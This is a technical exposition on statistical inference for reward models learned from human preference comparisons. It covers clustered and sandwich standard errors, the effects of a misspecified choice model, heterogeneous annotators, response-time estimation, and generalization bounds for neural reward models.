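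H⁻¹ [ (1/n²) Σ gₖgₖᵀ ] H⁻¹, with the sum over annotators

The formula allows any pattern of dependence within an annotator's choices, but it requires different annotators to be independent.

Even slight dependence between an annotator's choices can matter. If each annotator makes k choices, and the gradient terms of any two choices by the same annotator have correlation c, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)c. With 36 annotators making 100 choices each and a correlation of 0.02, the variance is about three times as large, and the standard error of ŵ₂ rises from 0.05 to 0.086. The 3,600 choices then give only as much information as about 1,200 independent ones. With few annotators, the clustered formula becomes unreliable and tends to give standard errors that are too small. A cluster bootstrap, which refits the model to random resamples of whole annotators, avoids the formula but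 also needs a reasonable number of annotators.

The same correction applies to rankings that the analyst has split into pairs, with each ranking treated as a cluster. Someone who treats the three pairs from each ranking of {A, B, C} as independent will report variances of 3.30/n and 3.05/n, when the true ones are 4.41/n and 4.24/n. The nominal 95% intervals will cover the true weights only 91% and 90% of the time.

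Adaptive queries also create dependence between different people's choices. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes valid inference for reward models as largely an open problem when data collection is adaptive and annotators differ.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models differences in annotators' reliability. It multiplies the reward by a reliability that depends on the annotator's characteristics, such as age and education. This reliability acts as an inverse temperature, but it can be negative for annotators who tend to prefer the worse answer. The log loss is no longer convex in the reward weights and reliability weights together, so the algorithm alternates gradient steps between the two sets and needs a starting point close enough to the true weights.

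Estimating reliability makes the reward less certain. If the information matrix has blocks J_rr for the reward weights, J_ss for the reliability weights and J_rs for their interaction, the information that remains about the reward weights is

J_rr − J_rs J_ss⁻¹ J_rsᵀ

The subtracted term is the part of the evidence that a change in reliability could explain equally well. In simulations with three reward weights, two reliability weights and 200 to 600 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals covered the true weights 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. Coverage for the rewards of particular answers was slightly lower in the smaller samples, about 92% to 94%.

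Liu and colleagues then apply the method to PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people in 75 countries rated language-model answers. They turn the ratings into 42,306 pairwise comparisons and fit a reward that is linear in 2,048 features from a small language model. The intervals for many reliability weights exclude zero. For example, people who were somewhat familiar with language models appeared more reliable than the baseline group.

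These intervals are probably less trustworthy than the simulated ones. The theory assumes independent comparisons, but each person contributes about 28 on average, and several can come from the same set of ratings. The theory also assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the number of comparisons grows. The training set has about 34,000 comparisons, which is 17 per reward weight and far fewer than d² (4.2 million).

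The estimated rewards of two answers have correlated errors because both use the same fitted weights. The variance of their difference is therefore aᵀVa, where a is the difference between the two feature vectors and V is the covariance of the fitted weights. Liu and colleagues instead add the variances of the two rewards, reasoning that the answers are independent because they come from different language models. In the running example, this gives 8/n + 9/n = 17/n for A and B, whereas the correct variance is 5/n. The resulting interval would be 1.8 times as wide as it should be, and an analyst who relied on it would declare many ties where the correct interval would show a difference.

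## What the weights converge to when the choice model is wrong

No one chooses exactly by the softmax formula. When the formula is wrong, the fitted weights usually still converge as n grows, but their limits can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

### The closest model

Halbert White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed what maximum likelihood estimates converge to when no parameter values make the model correct. The population loss is still a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and modelled choice probabilities, averaged over choice sets. The fitted weights therefore converge to the weights w° that minimise this average divergence, provided the minimiser is unique. If the softmax model is correct, w° equals w*.

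Each choice set counts in proportion to its share of the data, so w° can depend on which choice sets the analyst presented. Suppose a reader values one source but gains nothing from a second. The reader picks an answer with one source over an unsourced answer 75% of the time, and picks an answer with two sources over an unsourced answer 75% of the time as well. The analyst's only feature is the number of sources, so in the model each source adds the same amount of value.

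| Share of comparisons with one source (the rest have two) | Limit of the fitted weight |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.57 |
| 0% | 0.55 |

The reader is the same in every row. With an even mix, the model's predictions are a compromise, 66% for one source and 79% for two, and both are wrong.

Pukdee and colleagues decompose the loss and get the same result for pairwise choices. They tested it in a simulation where the true reward was a similarity score computed by a small neural network. In one version, choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. In the other, they added cycles, which no reward function can reproduce because a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and c usually beats a.

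Adding a balanced cycle to the choice probabilities leaves the closest reward unchanged. In the running example, if the reader compares each pair of A, B and C equally often, we can raise the probability that A beats B from 0.60 to 0.70 and that B beats C from 0.67 to 0.77, and lower the probability that A beats C from 0.75 to 0.65. Each answer's expected number of wins stays the same, so the fitted weights still converge to (ln 3, ln 2).

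| Comparisons | Reward error, no cycles | Probability error, no cycles | Reward error, cycles | Probability error, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.069 | 0.253 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.043 | 0.150 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.028 | 0.073 | 0.066 |

With cycles, the reward error kept falling, as the theory predicts. The error in the choice probabilities fell much more slowly and was still 0.066 at the largest sample size, compared with 0.028 under the correct model. It was still falling slightly, but it can't reach zero. The problem would not have been detectable from the reward estimates alone. In real data, there is no reason to expect cycles to balance, so the closest reward could move as well.

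### Standard errors under a wrong model

The fitted weights are still approximately normal around w°, but with a different covariance. Let H be the curvature of the population loss at w°, and let V be the covariance of the gradient terms m − φ(x) there. The Taylor expansion used for a correct model now gives a covariance of approximately

H⁻¹ V H⁻¹ / n

Under a correct model V equals H, and the formula reduces to J⁻¹/n. *5601 Notes* (Geyer, 2003) derives the general version step by step and explains that it is called the sandwich estimator because V sits between two copies of H⁻¹. To estimate it, the analyst computes H at the fitted weights and replaces V with the average of each gradient term times its transpose. The clustered formula uses the same calculation after summing the gradient terms within each annotator.

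For the reader who ignores second sources, with an even mix of questions, H is 0.439 and V is 0.476. The robust variance is 2.47/n and the ordinary formula gives 2.28/n, so the robust standard error is only 4% larger. The resulting interval has the right coverage for 0.67, which lies between the value of a first source, 1.10, and the value of a second, zero.

The statistician David Freedman argued in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009) that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich estimator may correct the variance but ignores the bias, and the parameters may mean little except as a description of the data.

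### Options the person did not have

An analyst can also get the choice set wrong. Suppose the analyst records every choice as a choice from {A, B, C}, but B was available only half the time. When B was missing, the reader picked A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. Averaging the two situations gives shares of 5/8 for A, 1/6 for B and 5/24 for C, so the fitted weights converge to

(ln 3, ln(4/5)), or about (1.10, −0.22)

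The estimated weight on sources is correct, because A and C were always available together. But the model treats each of B's absences as a rejection, so the reader appears to dislike brevity, even though its true weight is ln 2. The estimated weight on brevity has the wrong sign whenever B is missing more than 40% of the time. The fitted model still reproduces the overall shares of A, B and C exactly.

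Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. The paper sorts such errors by how the robot's assumed set of options overlaps with the real one, and by whether the person had access to the best option in either set. In simulations where a person demonstrated routes across grids containing lava, the researchers measured regret, defined as the return lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

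The missing B is a case where the assumed set is too large but the person did have the best option. In the simulations, this error helped slightly on average, with a mean regret of −0.04. The simulated person always chose the best available route, so when the best route was available, the worse routes in the assumed set would not have changed the choice even if they had been available too. But a softmax reader who picked C with B missing would have picked B some of the time if it had been available.

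The worst errors occurred when the person lacked the best option and the person's choice set and the robot's assumed set each contained options missing from the other. Mean regret in these cases was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7. In one case, the person could choose only between two poor routes and picked the slightly better one. All the alternatives in the robot's assumed set were shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set to make such reversals less likely. This is safer for nearly error-free demonstrations than for noisy choices, because when choices are noisy, a set that is too large can also reverse the sign of a weight.

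### Options the analyst left out

Leaving out options that the person did have can be harmless. McFadden (1978), in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, considered households that choose among too many dwellings for an analyst to list. The analyst can keep the chosen dwelling and a sample of the others. Let π(D | i) be the probability that the analyst keeps the set D when the household chooses i. Given that the analyst kept D, the probability that the household chose i is

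exp(r(i)) π(D | i) / Σ exp(r(j)) π(D | j), with the sum over all j in D

If the analyst would have drawn the set D with the same probability whichever of its options was chosen, π cancels and the ordinary log loss gives consistent weights. This is the case when the analyst keeps the chosen option and one other picked uniformly at random. If the probabilities differ but are all positive, the analyst has to add ln π(D | j) to the reward of each option j in D.

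Suppose the reader chooses from {A, B, C}, where A is sourced and B and C are unsourced, and the analyst keeps the chosen answer plus a random one from the other group. The analyst then keeps {A, C} every time the reader picks C, but only half the time the reader picks A. Among the recorded {A, C} pairs, A therefore wins with odds of 3 to 2 instead of 3 to 1, and the uncorrected weight on sources converges to ln 1.5 instead of ln 3. Adding ln(1/2) to A's reward while fitting restores ln 3. The weight on brevity is correct either way, because the sampling rule is the same for B and C.

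McFadden's result relies on the softmax model being true for the full set of options. It also doesn't cover comparisons that a developer constructs by a different rule, such as best-of-N sampling. Here the developer draws N responses from a language model and labels the best one as chosen. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such data if the judge makes no mistakes. When the rejected response is a separate random draw, the learned reward is

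ln(probability of being the best of N / probability of being drawn), plus a constant

If the language model produces A, B and C equally often, the learned weights are (ln 5, ln 3) for N = 2 and (ln 65, ln 15) for N = 4. They depend on N and on how the reader ranks the three answers, but not on how much the reader prefers one to another. The weights rank the answers correctly, but they would not be enough to evaluate a gamble between them.

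Developers more often take the rejected response from the same N candidates as the chosen one. The better response then wins every recorded comparison. If the reward model can represent the true order, the data are therefore separated and the learned reward grows without limit. The paper proves that if the developer bounds the rewards, the learned reward approaches the bounded version of the independent-draw target as N grows.

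### Mixed temperatures

Pooling people who share the same weights but choose at different temperatures also changes the limit. If half the choices from {A, B, C} come from the original reader and half from a reader with the same weights at temperature 2, the fitted weights converge to (0.81, 0.50). This is between the limits from fitting each reader separately, (1.10, 0.69) and (0.55, 0.35). The ratio of the pooled weights, 1.61, is close to the true 1.58.

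For pairwise choices, the ratios are exactly right if the choice probabilities depend on the feature differences a only through w*·a and, for every w, the expected value of w·a given w*·a is a multiple of w*·a. The second condition holds if a is normally distributed with mean zero. The log loss is a convex function of the predicted log-odds, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing w·a with its expected value given w*·a cannot raise the population loss. That expected value is a multiple of w*·a, so for any weights w, some multiple of w* does at least as well. The same argument covers noise that isn't Gumbel. Paul Ruud published conditions of this kind for discrete choice models in 1983.

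The condition fails when different people answer different questions. Suppose the original reader compares A with C, while someone with the same weights but temperature 1/2 compares B with C. The fitted weight on sources converges to ln 3 (1.10) and the weight on brevity to 2 ln 2 (1.39). The model then predicts that people prefer B to A 57% of the time, although both people prefer A.

Combining several types of feedback carries the same risk, since demonstrating a movement is often harder than comparing two. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using a rationality coefficient β, the inverse of the temperature. They asked simulated people to give feedback as if they had a known reward, fitted β to that feedback, and then used it to infer an unknown reward. When people were very noisy, the fitted β led to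 much better reward estimates than the common default of β = 1, and about as good as those from the true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If someone picks an option whose reward is g below the best, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βg). For a reader who picks C over A, the probability under the true weights is 1/4 if β = 1 but 1/244 if β = 5. With a high β, a single such mistake can make the true weights look almost impossible. In a large sample of one type of feedback, the wrong β would only rescale the weights, but Ghosal and colleagues inferred rewards from only five pieces of feedback at a time, combined with a prior. The calibration also assumes that people are as noisy when they pursue an assigned reward as when they pursue their own.

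An analyst without a calibration phase can fit the temperatures along with the reward, as Liu and colleagues do for annotators with different characteristics. They set the scale by holding part of the reliability function fixed, which works only if the fitted part cannot reproduce the fixed part. If the analyst sets a baseline reliability of 1 and then adds a fitted intercept, the scale is undetermined again.

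### Mixed preferences

People may also want different things. Suppose 60% of readers choose A over B with odds of 1 to 4, and the other 40% do so with odds of 9 to 1. Each reader follows the softmax model exactly. In the pooled data, A wins with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48, so the fitted value of w₁ − w₂ converges to ln(0.48/0.52), which is −0.080. The average value among the readers is

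0.6 ln(1/4) + 0.4 ln 9 = +0.047

The fitted model ranks B above A, even though A has the higher average reward. Pooling choices gives strong preferences less weight than averaging rewards does, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the 40% preferred A with odds of 99 to 1, their log-odds would roughly double, but the pooled probability of choosing A would rise by only 0.036.

The pooled ranking also depends on which other options are in the data. Suppose the readers also compare both answers with C. Readers in the larger group prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1 and B to C with odds of 36 to 1. Those in the smaller group prefer A to C and C to B, each with odds of 3 to 1. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted weights converge to about (1.25, 1.08). The model now ranks A above B by 0.17, although no reader's preference between A and B has changed.

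When all pairs are compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model with a free score for each option ranks the options by their average probability of winning. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) with showing that preference learning combines people's preferences this way when the data leave out the context that explains why they disagree.

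Whether this is an error depends on the aim. A developer who wants to predict how often a random reader will prefer A to B should use 0.48. Maximising average reward instead requires the average weights, which means comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and that comparison depends on an assumption about temperature. If the 40% have a temperature of 1/2, their odds of 9 to 1 reflect a reward difference of only ln 3. The average is then −0.39, so B has the higher average reward.

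### Recovering the average

If each anonymous reader compares A with B once, no method can recover the average, because a population in which everyone picks A with probability 0.48 would produce data with the same distribution, yet its average is −0.080. Echenique and colleagues cite two 2025 results on the wider problem. Shirali and colleagues proved that a method cannot be both consistent and sample-efficient without information about who gave which answer. Gölz and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, a policy trained on a pooled Bradley-Terry reward can fall far short of the best achievable average utility.

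Consistency and efficiency can conflict, because offering pairs with smaller feature differences reduces the bias but requires more data. For a small reward difference z, the softmax probability is close to 1/2 + z/4, which is linear in z, so averaging probabilities is nearly the same as averaging rewards. Suppose features vary by degrees, and the analyst offers pairs whose feature difference is a tenth of the difference between A and B. The two groups then pick the A-like answer 46.5% and 55.5% of the time, and the pooled probability is 0.5011. Multiplying its log-odds by ten gives 0.045, close to the true average of 0.047. But readers would have to make about 760,000 comparisons before a 95% interval for the pooled probability could be expected to exclude one half.

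Economists often use mixed logit, which treats each person's weights as a random draw from a distribution whose form the analyst chooses, such as a normal distribution. The analyst averages the choice probabilities over this distribution and finds the mean and spread of the weights that minimise the log loss. The estimated mean is consistent if the chosen form is correct and the data can determine the distribution's parameters. The data can't do so if each person chooses only once, from the same pair, because many combinations of mean and spread give a choice probability of 0.48.

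Labels that link each choice to an annotator help. If each annotator compares A with B on two independent occasions, 34.8% will pick A both times, compared with 23.0% if everyone had the same 0.48 probability of picking A. If the analyst knows that there are exactly two groups, three answers per annotator are enough to determine the groups' sizes and probabilities. Without such an assumption, k answers per annotator determine only the first k moments of the distribution of probabilities, and these don't determine the average log-odds. An analyst with many choices from each annotator can fit separate weights and average them, but the weights will be infinite for any annotator whose choices are separated.

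Echenique and colleagues use response times instead. They assume a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence at an average rate v, the difference in reward between two options, and answers when the total first reaches b or −b. The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model with log-odds 2bv. The average response time is b·tanh(bv)/v, so people with stronger preferences answer faster on average. With b = 1/2, the readers with odds of 9 to 1 would take about 16% less time on average than those with odds of 4 to 1.

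When the boundary b is known, the paper derives a function h of the response time t. The average of ±h(t), with a plus sign when the person picks the first option and a minus sign otherwise, is an unbiased estimate of the average v. This works for any distribution of preferences, even if each person answers only once. If b is unknown, one can estimate it from how rare very fast answers are, because a higher boundary makes them rarer. If rewards are linear in the features, regressing ±h(t) on the feature differences gives a consistent estimate of the average weights.

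In simulations and on data from an experiment in which people chose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, the response-time method performed about as well as one that was given b. The error of a method that used only choices stopped falling at a floor caused by the mixture of preferences. The response-time method's main assumption is that everyone has the same b, which is equivalent to a common temperature. Its basic model also treats the whole response time as deliberation, whereas someone comparing two long answers may spend most of it reading. The paper discusses adjustments for both problems, but standard preference data sets for language models do not yet record response times.

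### Checking the model

The softmax model makes a testable prediction about similar options. Suppose a developer offers a reader A, a near copy A′, and C. If the reader treats the copies as one answer, they will pick C a quarter of the time, as they would from {A, C}, and each copy 3/8 of the time. The softmax model predicts that they will pick C 1/7 of the time. Fitting the model to the reader's actual choices gives a weight on sources of ln 1.5 instead of ln 3. Several responses sampled from one language model can easily be near copies.

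To test for this, the analyst fits the weights separately to two kinds of choice set, here {A, C} and {A, A′, C}. If the softmax model is correct, both estimates converge to w*. For independent samples with estimated covariances C₁ and C₂, the statistic

(ŵ₁ − ŵ₂)ᵀ (C₁ + C₂)⁻¹ (ŵ₁ − ŵ₂)

where ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ are the two fitted weight vectors, has approximately a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom if the model is correct. Jerry Hausman and McFadden proposed a related test in 1984 that compares a fit to the full choice sets with a fit to a subset of the options.

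If the test fails because some options are similar, a nested model may fit better. McFadden's version has a similarity parameter σ between 0 and 1, and two identical options together count as 2^(1−σ) options. When σ is 0, the model is softmax, and as σ approaches 1, the two options count almost as one. The analyst has to decide in advance which options belong together.

A subset test on the original data would not detect that B was sometimes missing. The odds of A against C are 3 to 1 with or without B, and the odds of B against C are distorted to 4 to 5 however the analyst selects the choices. Offering the reader {B, C} in a controlled setting would expose the error, since the reader would choose B over C with odds of 2 to 1. With 100 choices from each source, the two estimates of the weight on brevity would differ by about 2.3 standard errors on average.

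Another check is calibration by subgroup, which compares predicted and actual choice frequencies in different parts of the data. The subgroups must be ones the fit does not balance automatically. The fit always matches the average of every feature in the chosen answers, so the overall number of sources in those answers will look right even for the reader who ignores second sources. Splitting the comparisons by number of sources reveals the problem. With 500 comparisons of each kind, the model predicts 66% for one source, but the observed frequency is about 75%, more than four standard errors higher. For mixed preferences, the useful split is by annotator or by a characteristic that predicts what annotators want. In the two-group example, this split would show frequencies of 20% and 90%, while the pooled model predicts 48% for everyone.

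An analyst who doesn't know which subgroups to examine can reweight the data towards different choice sets and refit. For the reader who ignores second sources, the weight would vary between 0.55 and 1.10, a far wider range than sampling error would explain in a large sample. Andreas Buja makes the same point about linear regression, where the distribution of the inputs affects the slopes if the true relationship isn't linear. Weights that stay stable under reweighting are reassuring only for the range of choice sets in the data.

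White's test checks whether H equals V. Vuong's *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* extends White's results to conditional likelihoods and derives specification tests for them. But H and V can also be equal when the model is wrong. If every recorded choice set is {A, B, C}, two weights can reproduce any three positive shares, so H equals V no matter how often B was actually unavailable, and White's test will not detect the error.

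## Reward functions computed by neural networks

So far, an analyst has chosen and measured the features. In a reward model for language-model responses, a neural network computes the features from the text, and the developer may train that network on the same choices used to learn the reward. The network's weights then have no unique true values to converge to, but the differences in reward between responses can still converge.

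### Why a network's weights are not identifiable

A very small network can reproduce the reward in the running example. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative sums with zero, and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

r(x) = v₁ max(0, u₁·φ(x)) + v₂ max(0, u₂·φ(x))

Setting u₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = ln 3, u₂ = (0, 1) and v₂ = ln 2 gives all four answers their true rewards. Swapping the two units gives the same rewards, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. So does doubling u₁ and halving v₁. A network with 32 hidden units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent orderings of those units, which no amount of data can distinguish.

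The swap also shows that the log loss is not convex in the network's weights. Halfway between the two orderings, both units have u = (1/2, 1/2) and v = (ln 6)/2, so A and B have the same reward, 0.90. For choices from {A, B, C}, the population loss is 1.028 nats at this midpoint, compared with 1.011 for either ordering. The convexity argument for consistency therefore doesn't apply to these weights.

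A developer who uses only the rewards can ignore this ambiguity. They need the fitted difference r̂(x) − r̂(y) to converge to the true difference r*(x) − r*(y) for the pairs of responses they care about.

### Frozen features and full training

In the simplest design, the developer freezes a pretrained language model and fits only a linear layer on top. The features can be the model's internal state at the end of the response, which is a list of 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. Because the features are frozen, the fitted reward is linear in them, and all the earlier checks apply with d equal to the length of the list. If the true reward is not linear in these features, the fitted weights converge to those of the closest linear reward.

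Shared features are essential here because most responses appear in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with a leaderboard of 130 language models, where each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. Estimating separate scores for N items takes on the order of N ln N random comparisons, or about 92,000 for 10,000 items, while a preference data set with 10,000 responses typically has 5,000 comparisons.

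Developers often train the whole language model together with the new layer, so the features change during fitting. An intermediate option is to train a small network on frozen features. The linear theory covers neither design, so guarantees for them have to come from a more general argument about classes of functions.

### From excess loss to reward differences

Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound that applies to both linear rewards and neural networks. They assume that the comparisons are independent, that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with true reward r*, and that r* belongs to the class of reward functions the developer searches. Every function in the class must take values between −B and B, and the learned reward r̂ must minimise the log loss over the whole class.

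The proof first limits the excess loss. As in Vapnik's theory, the excess loss of r̂ is at most twice the largest gap between the log loss and the population loss anywhere in the class. That gap depends on how rich the class is, which the proof measures by Rademacher complexity. Toss a coin for each of the n compared pairs, and look for the reward function whose differences best match the tosses, positive for heads and negative for tails. The complexity, written Radₙ, is the average over all possible tosses of the highest score

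(1/n) Σ ±(r(xᵢ) − r(yᵢ)), with a plus sign for heads and a minus sign for tails

If the class contains only one function, the score averages zero. For linear rewards with weights of length at most W and feature differences of length at most L, the complexity is at most WL/√n. A class that can match any pattern of tosses keeps a high score however large n is. With probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ 4 Radₙ + 6 ln(1 + exp(2B)) √(ln(2/δ)/n)

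If the excess loss is small, the fitted choice probabilities are accurate on average. The excess loss is an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, and for two options that divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the true and fitted probabilities. An excess loss of 0.005 nats therefore means that the root-mean-square error in the fitted probabilities is at most 0.05. This bound holds even if the rewards are unbounded.

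Getting from probabilities to rewards does require a bound, because very different rewards can give almost the same probability. Reward differences of 8 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.99995. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the curvature of the loss in the reward difference is at least

c = exp(2B) / (1 + exp(2B))²

and a function with at least this curvature rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from its minimum. So, on the compared pairs,

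mean squared error in reward differences ≤ (2/c) × excess loss

The factor 2/c is 19 for B = 1, 113 for B = 2 and about 44,000 for B = 5. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) cites this exponential growth as a reason to judge a reward model by how often it ranks pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the reward keeps the best response first. The right order is enough for picking the best of several responses, but not for comparing gambles.

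The constants in the bound are too large for it to be useful in choosing a sample size. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the second term of the excess-loss bound alone requires about 275 billion comparisons to guarantee a typical error of 0.1 in the reward differences. If the reader compares A with B and A with C equally often, the linear theory gives that precision after about 950 comparisons. The bound on the squared error also shrinks slowly, like 1/√n when Radₙ does, so halving the typical error takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four.

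Faster rates are possible under stronger assumptions. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) considers a finite list of candidate language models, one of which is the target, and assumes that preferences depend on the target's own response probabilities. The divergence between the target and the model that best fits the comparisons is then of order 1/n. The slow rate in the general bound may therefore come from the proof technique rather than from difficulty in learning the reward.

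### Connectivity

The bound so far covers only pairs like those in the data. To extend it to a chosen set of test pairs, Pukdee and colleagues define the connectivity of the data. Write Δf for the difference f(x) − f(y) that a reward function f gives to a pair. Connectivity is the smallest value of

λ = [mean of (Δf − Δg)² over compared pairs] / [mean of (Δf − Δg)² over test pairs]

for any two reward functions f and g in the class that disagree on the test pairs. If λ is small, two reward functions can nearly agree on everything the person compared and still disagree strongly on the test pairs. The mean squared error on the test pairs is at most 1/λ times the error on the compared pairs. When the two kinds of pair have the same distribution, λ is 1.

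For linear rewards, let Σ again be the average of aaᵀ over the compared feature differences, and let Σ_test be the same average over the test pairs. Then λ is the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_test^(−1/2) Σ Σ_test^(−1/2)

Suppose the reader compares each pair of A, B and C equally often, and the test pairs are all six pairs of the four answers. Then λ is 1/2, so the squared error can at most double. If instead 99% of the comparisons are {A, B} and 1% are {A, C}, λ falls to 0.0075, and the squared error can grow by a factor of about 130.

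Enlarging the class of reward functions can lower λ but never raise it, because a larger class contains more pairs of functions that might disagree. For example, add a third hidden unit to the small network, equal to max(0, φ₁ + φ₂ − 1). This unit is 0 for A, B and C and 1 for D. Two networks that differ only in their output weights on this unit agree on every comparison among A, B and C, but they can give D any two rewards, so λ drops from 1/2 to 0. Pukdee and colleagues suggest computing λ for linear rewards as a quick check, since a network class that includes those rewards can't have a higher λ. However, a high λ for the linear class doesn't guarantee a high λ for the network class.

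Connectivity limits the error in the rewards, but whether an error changes a ranking also depends on the margin, the true difference in reward between the two responses. An error smaller than the margin can't reverse the order. For any threshold k, the share of test pairs that the fitted reward ranks correctly is therefore at least

(share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − (mean squared error)/k²

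If 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.025, at least 80% are in the right order.

### Tests of the theory

Pukdee and colleagues tested these predictions in their simulation with 16 items and a true reward computed by a small network. They kept the true reward fixed and varied how they drew the rejected responses. At one extreme, nearly all rejected responses had very low rewards, and at the other, nearly all had high ones. To measure connectivity, they trained two networks to agree on the compared pairs while disagreeing on the test responses. (They used a version of λ with the variance of f − g in the denominator, which makes it twice as large.)

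Connectivity peaked at 3.97 when rejected responses had slightly lower rewards than a uniform draw would give. It fell to 0.033 at the low-reward extreme and 0.006 at the high-reward extreme. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it was also poor for some data sets with high connectivity. This fits the definition, since λ describes the two functions that are hardest to tell apart, and the true reward may not be one of them. The smallest values are uncertain because repeated estimates at the low-reward extreme had a standard deviation nearly as large as their mean, and because a search that stops early overestimates connectivity.

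The simulation also confirmed that the margin affects ranking accuracy. When the true rewards kept their order but were evenly spaced, the fitted rewards ranked pairs more accurately, especially in small samples. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

To test on real preferences, the researchers froze Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and fitted linear layers to 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets. They tested all four fitted models on the same UltraFeedback prompts and responses, and used another reward model to determine the correct answers.

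| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. This mismatch could explain why the two safety datasets have lower connectivity and accuracy than SHP, despite larger margins. UltraFeedback also has lower connectivity and larger margins than SHP, but it has the highest accuracy.

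The pattern fits the theory, but four data sets are weak evidence for an explanation with two variables. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, yet accuracy on it was no lower. UltraFeedback's connectivity should be close to 1, because its training and test pairs come from the same source, but the estimate is 0.0009. The connectivity estimates are therefore probably far from the population values, and may mostly reflect directions that few pairs in the sample cover.

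The margins in the table are also learned, whereas the theorem refers to the true margins. A difference of 11, read as log-odds, means odds of about 60,000 to 1, but these models misrank about a fifth to a quarter of the test pairs. With 4,096 features, 10,000 comparisons provide only about 2.4 per weight, which is few enough for separation or near-separation to inflate the rewards.

### A true reward outside the class

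The true reward of a written answer is unlikely to match any particular network exactly. Pukdee and colleagues extend their bound to this case by adding two terms that do not shrink with n. One is the error of the best reward in the class on the test pairs. The other is (ε/c)²/λ, up to a constant factor, where ε is the typical error in that reward's choice probabilities. If B = 2 and ε is only 0.02, (ε/c)² is about 1.3 before dividing by λ.

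Pukdee and colleagues show in their later paper on best-of-N data that the second term is unnecessary when the class is convex, meaning that the average of any two reward functions in the class is also in it. A small step from the best function towards any other function in a convex class stays in the class, so it can't lower the population loss. The excess loss therefore directly bounds the distance from the best function.

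Linear rewards with a limit on the length of the weight vector form a convex class, but networks of a fixed size generally don't, because averaging two of them can require a network twice as large. Without convexity, there may be no single best reward for the fitted reward to converge to. Suppose a reader likes sources and brevity equally, but each reward function in the class can use only one of these features. The best reward based on sources and the best one based on brevity have the same population loss, so the fitted reward can switch between them from sample to sample, however large n is, even though its loss converges.

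### Networks that grow with the data

A developer can reduce the error from a limited class by using a larger network as the data grow. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, work out how fast to do this. They split the excess loss into a random part, which increases with the size of the network, and an approximation error, which decreases with it. If the reward has d inputs and smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the best balance in their bound gives a squared reward error of order

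n^(−β/(d + 2β))

apart from logarithms. The depth of the network grows almost like √n when d is much larger than β.

When β = 2, halving the squared error takes 128 times as many comparisons with 10 inputs and 2²⁰⁵⁰ times as many with 4,096 inputs. The theorem can therefore explain success with language-model features only if the reward has a simpler structure, such as depending on a few combinations of those features.

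The theorem also assumes that the same fixed set of actions recurs in every situation and that enough comparisons link each action to the others. Responses to new prompts are not a fixed set of actions, so this condition has no direct equivalent in most language-model data.

Luo and colleagues ran simulations in which they trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters on 16,384 comparisons. They measured regret, the reward lost by taking the action that the fitted reward ranks first. Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose once random error dominated. Many intermediate sizes did almost equally well, so a developer doesn't need to find the exact best size.

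Clear preferences tighten the bound on regret for a given error in the rewards. In general, Luo and colleagues bound regret by a multiple of the cube root of the squared reward error. If the best action is always ahead by a clear gap, the bound approaches a multiple of the squared error. For a squared error of 0.001, ignoring constants, the general bound is 0.1, and the bound with a clear gap approaches 0.001.

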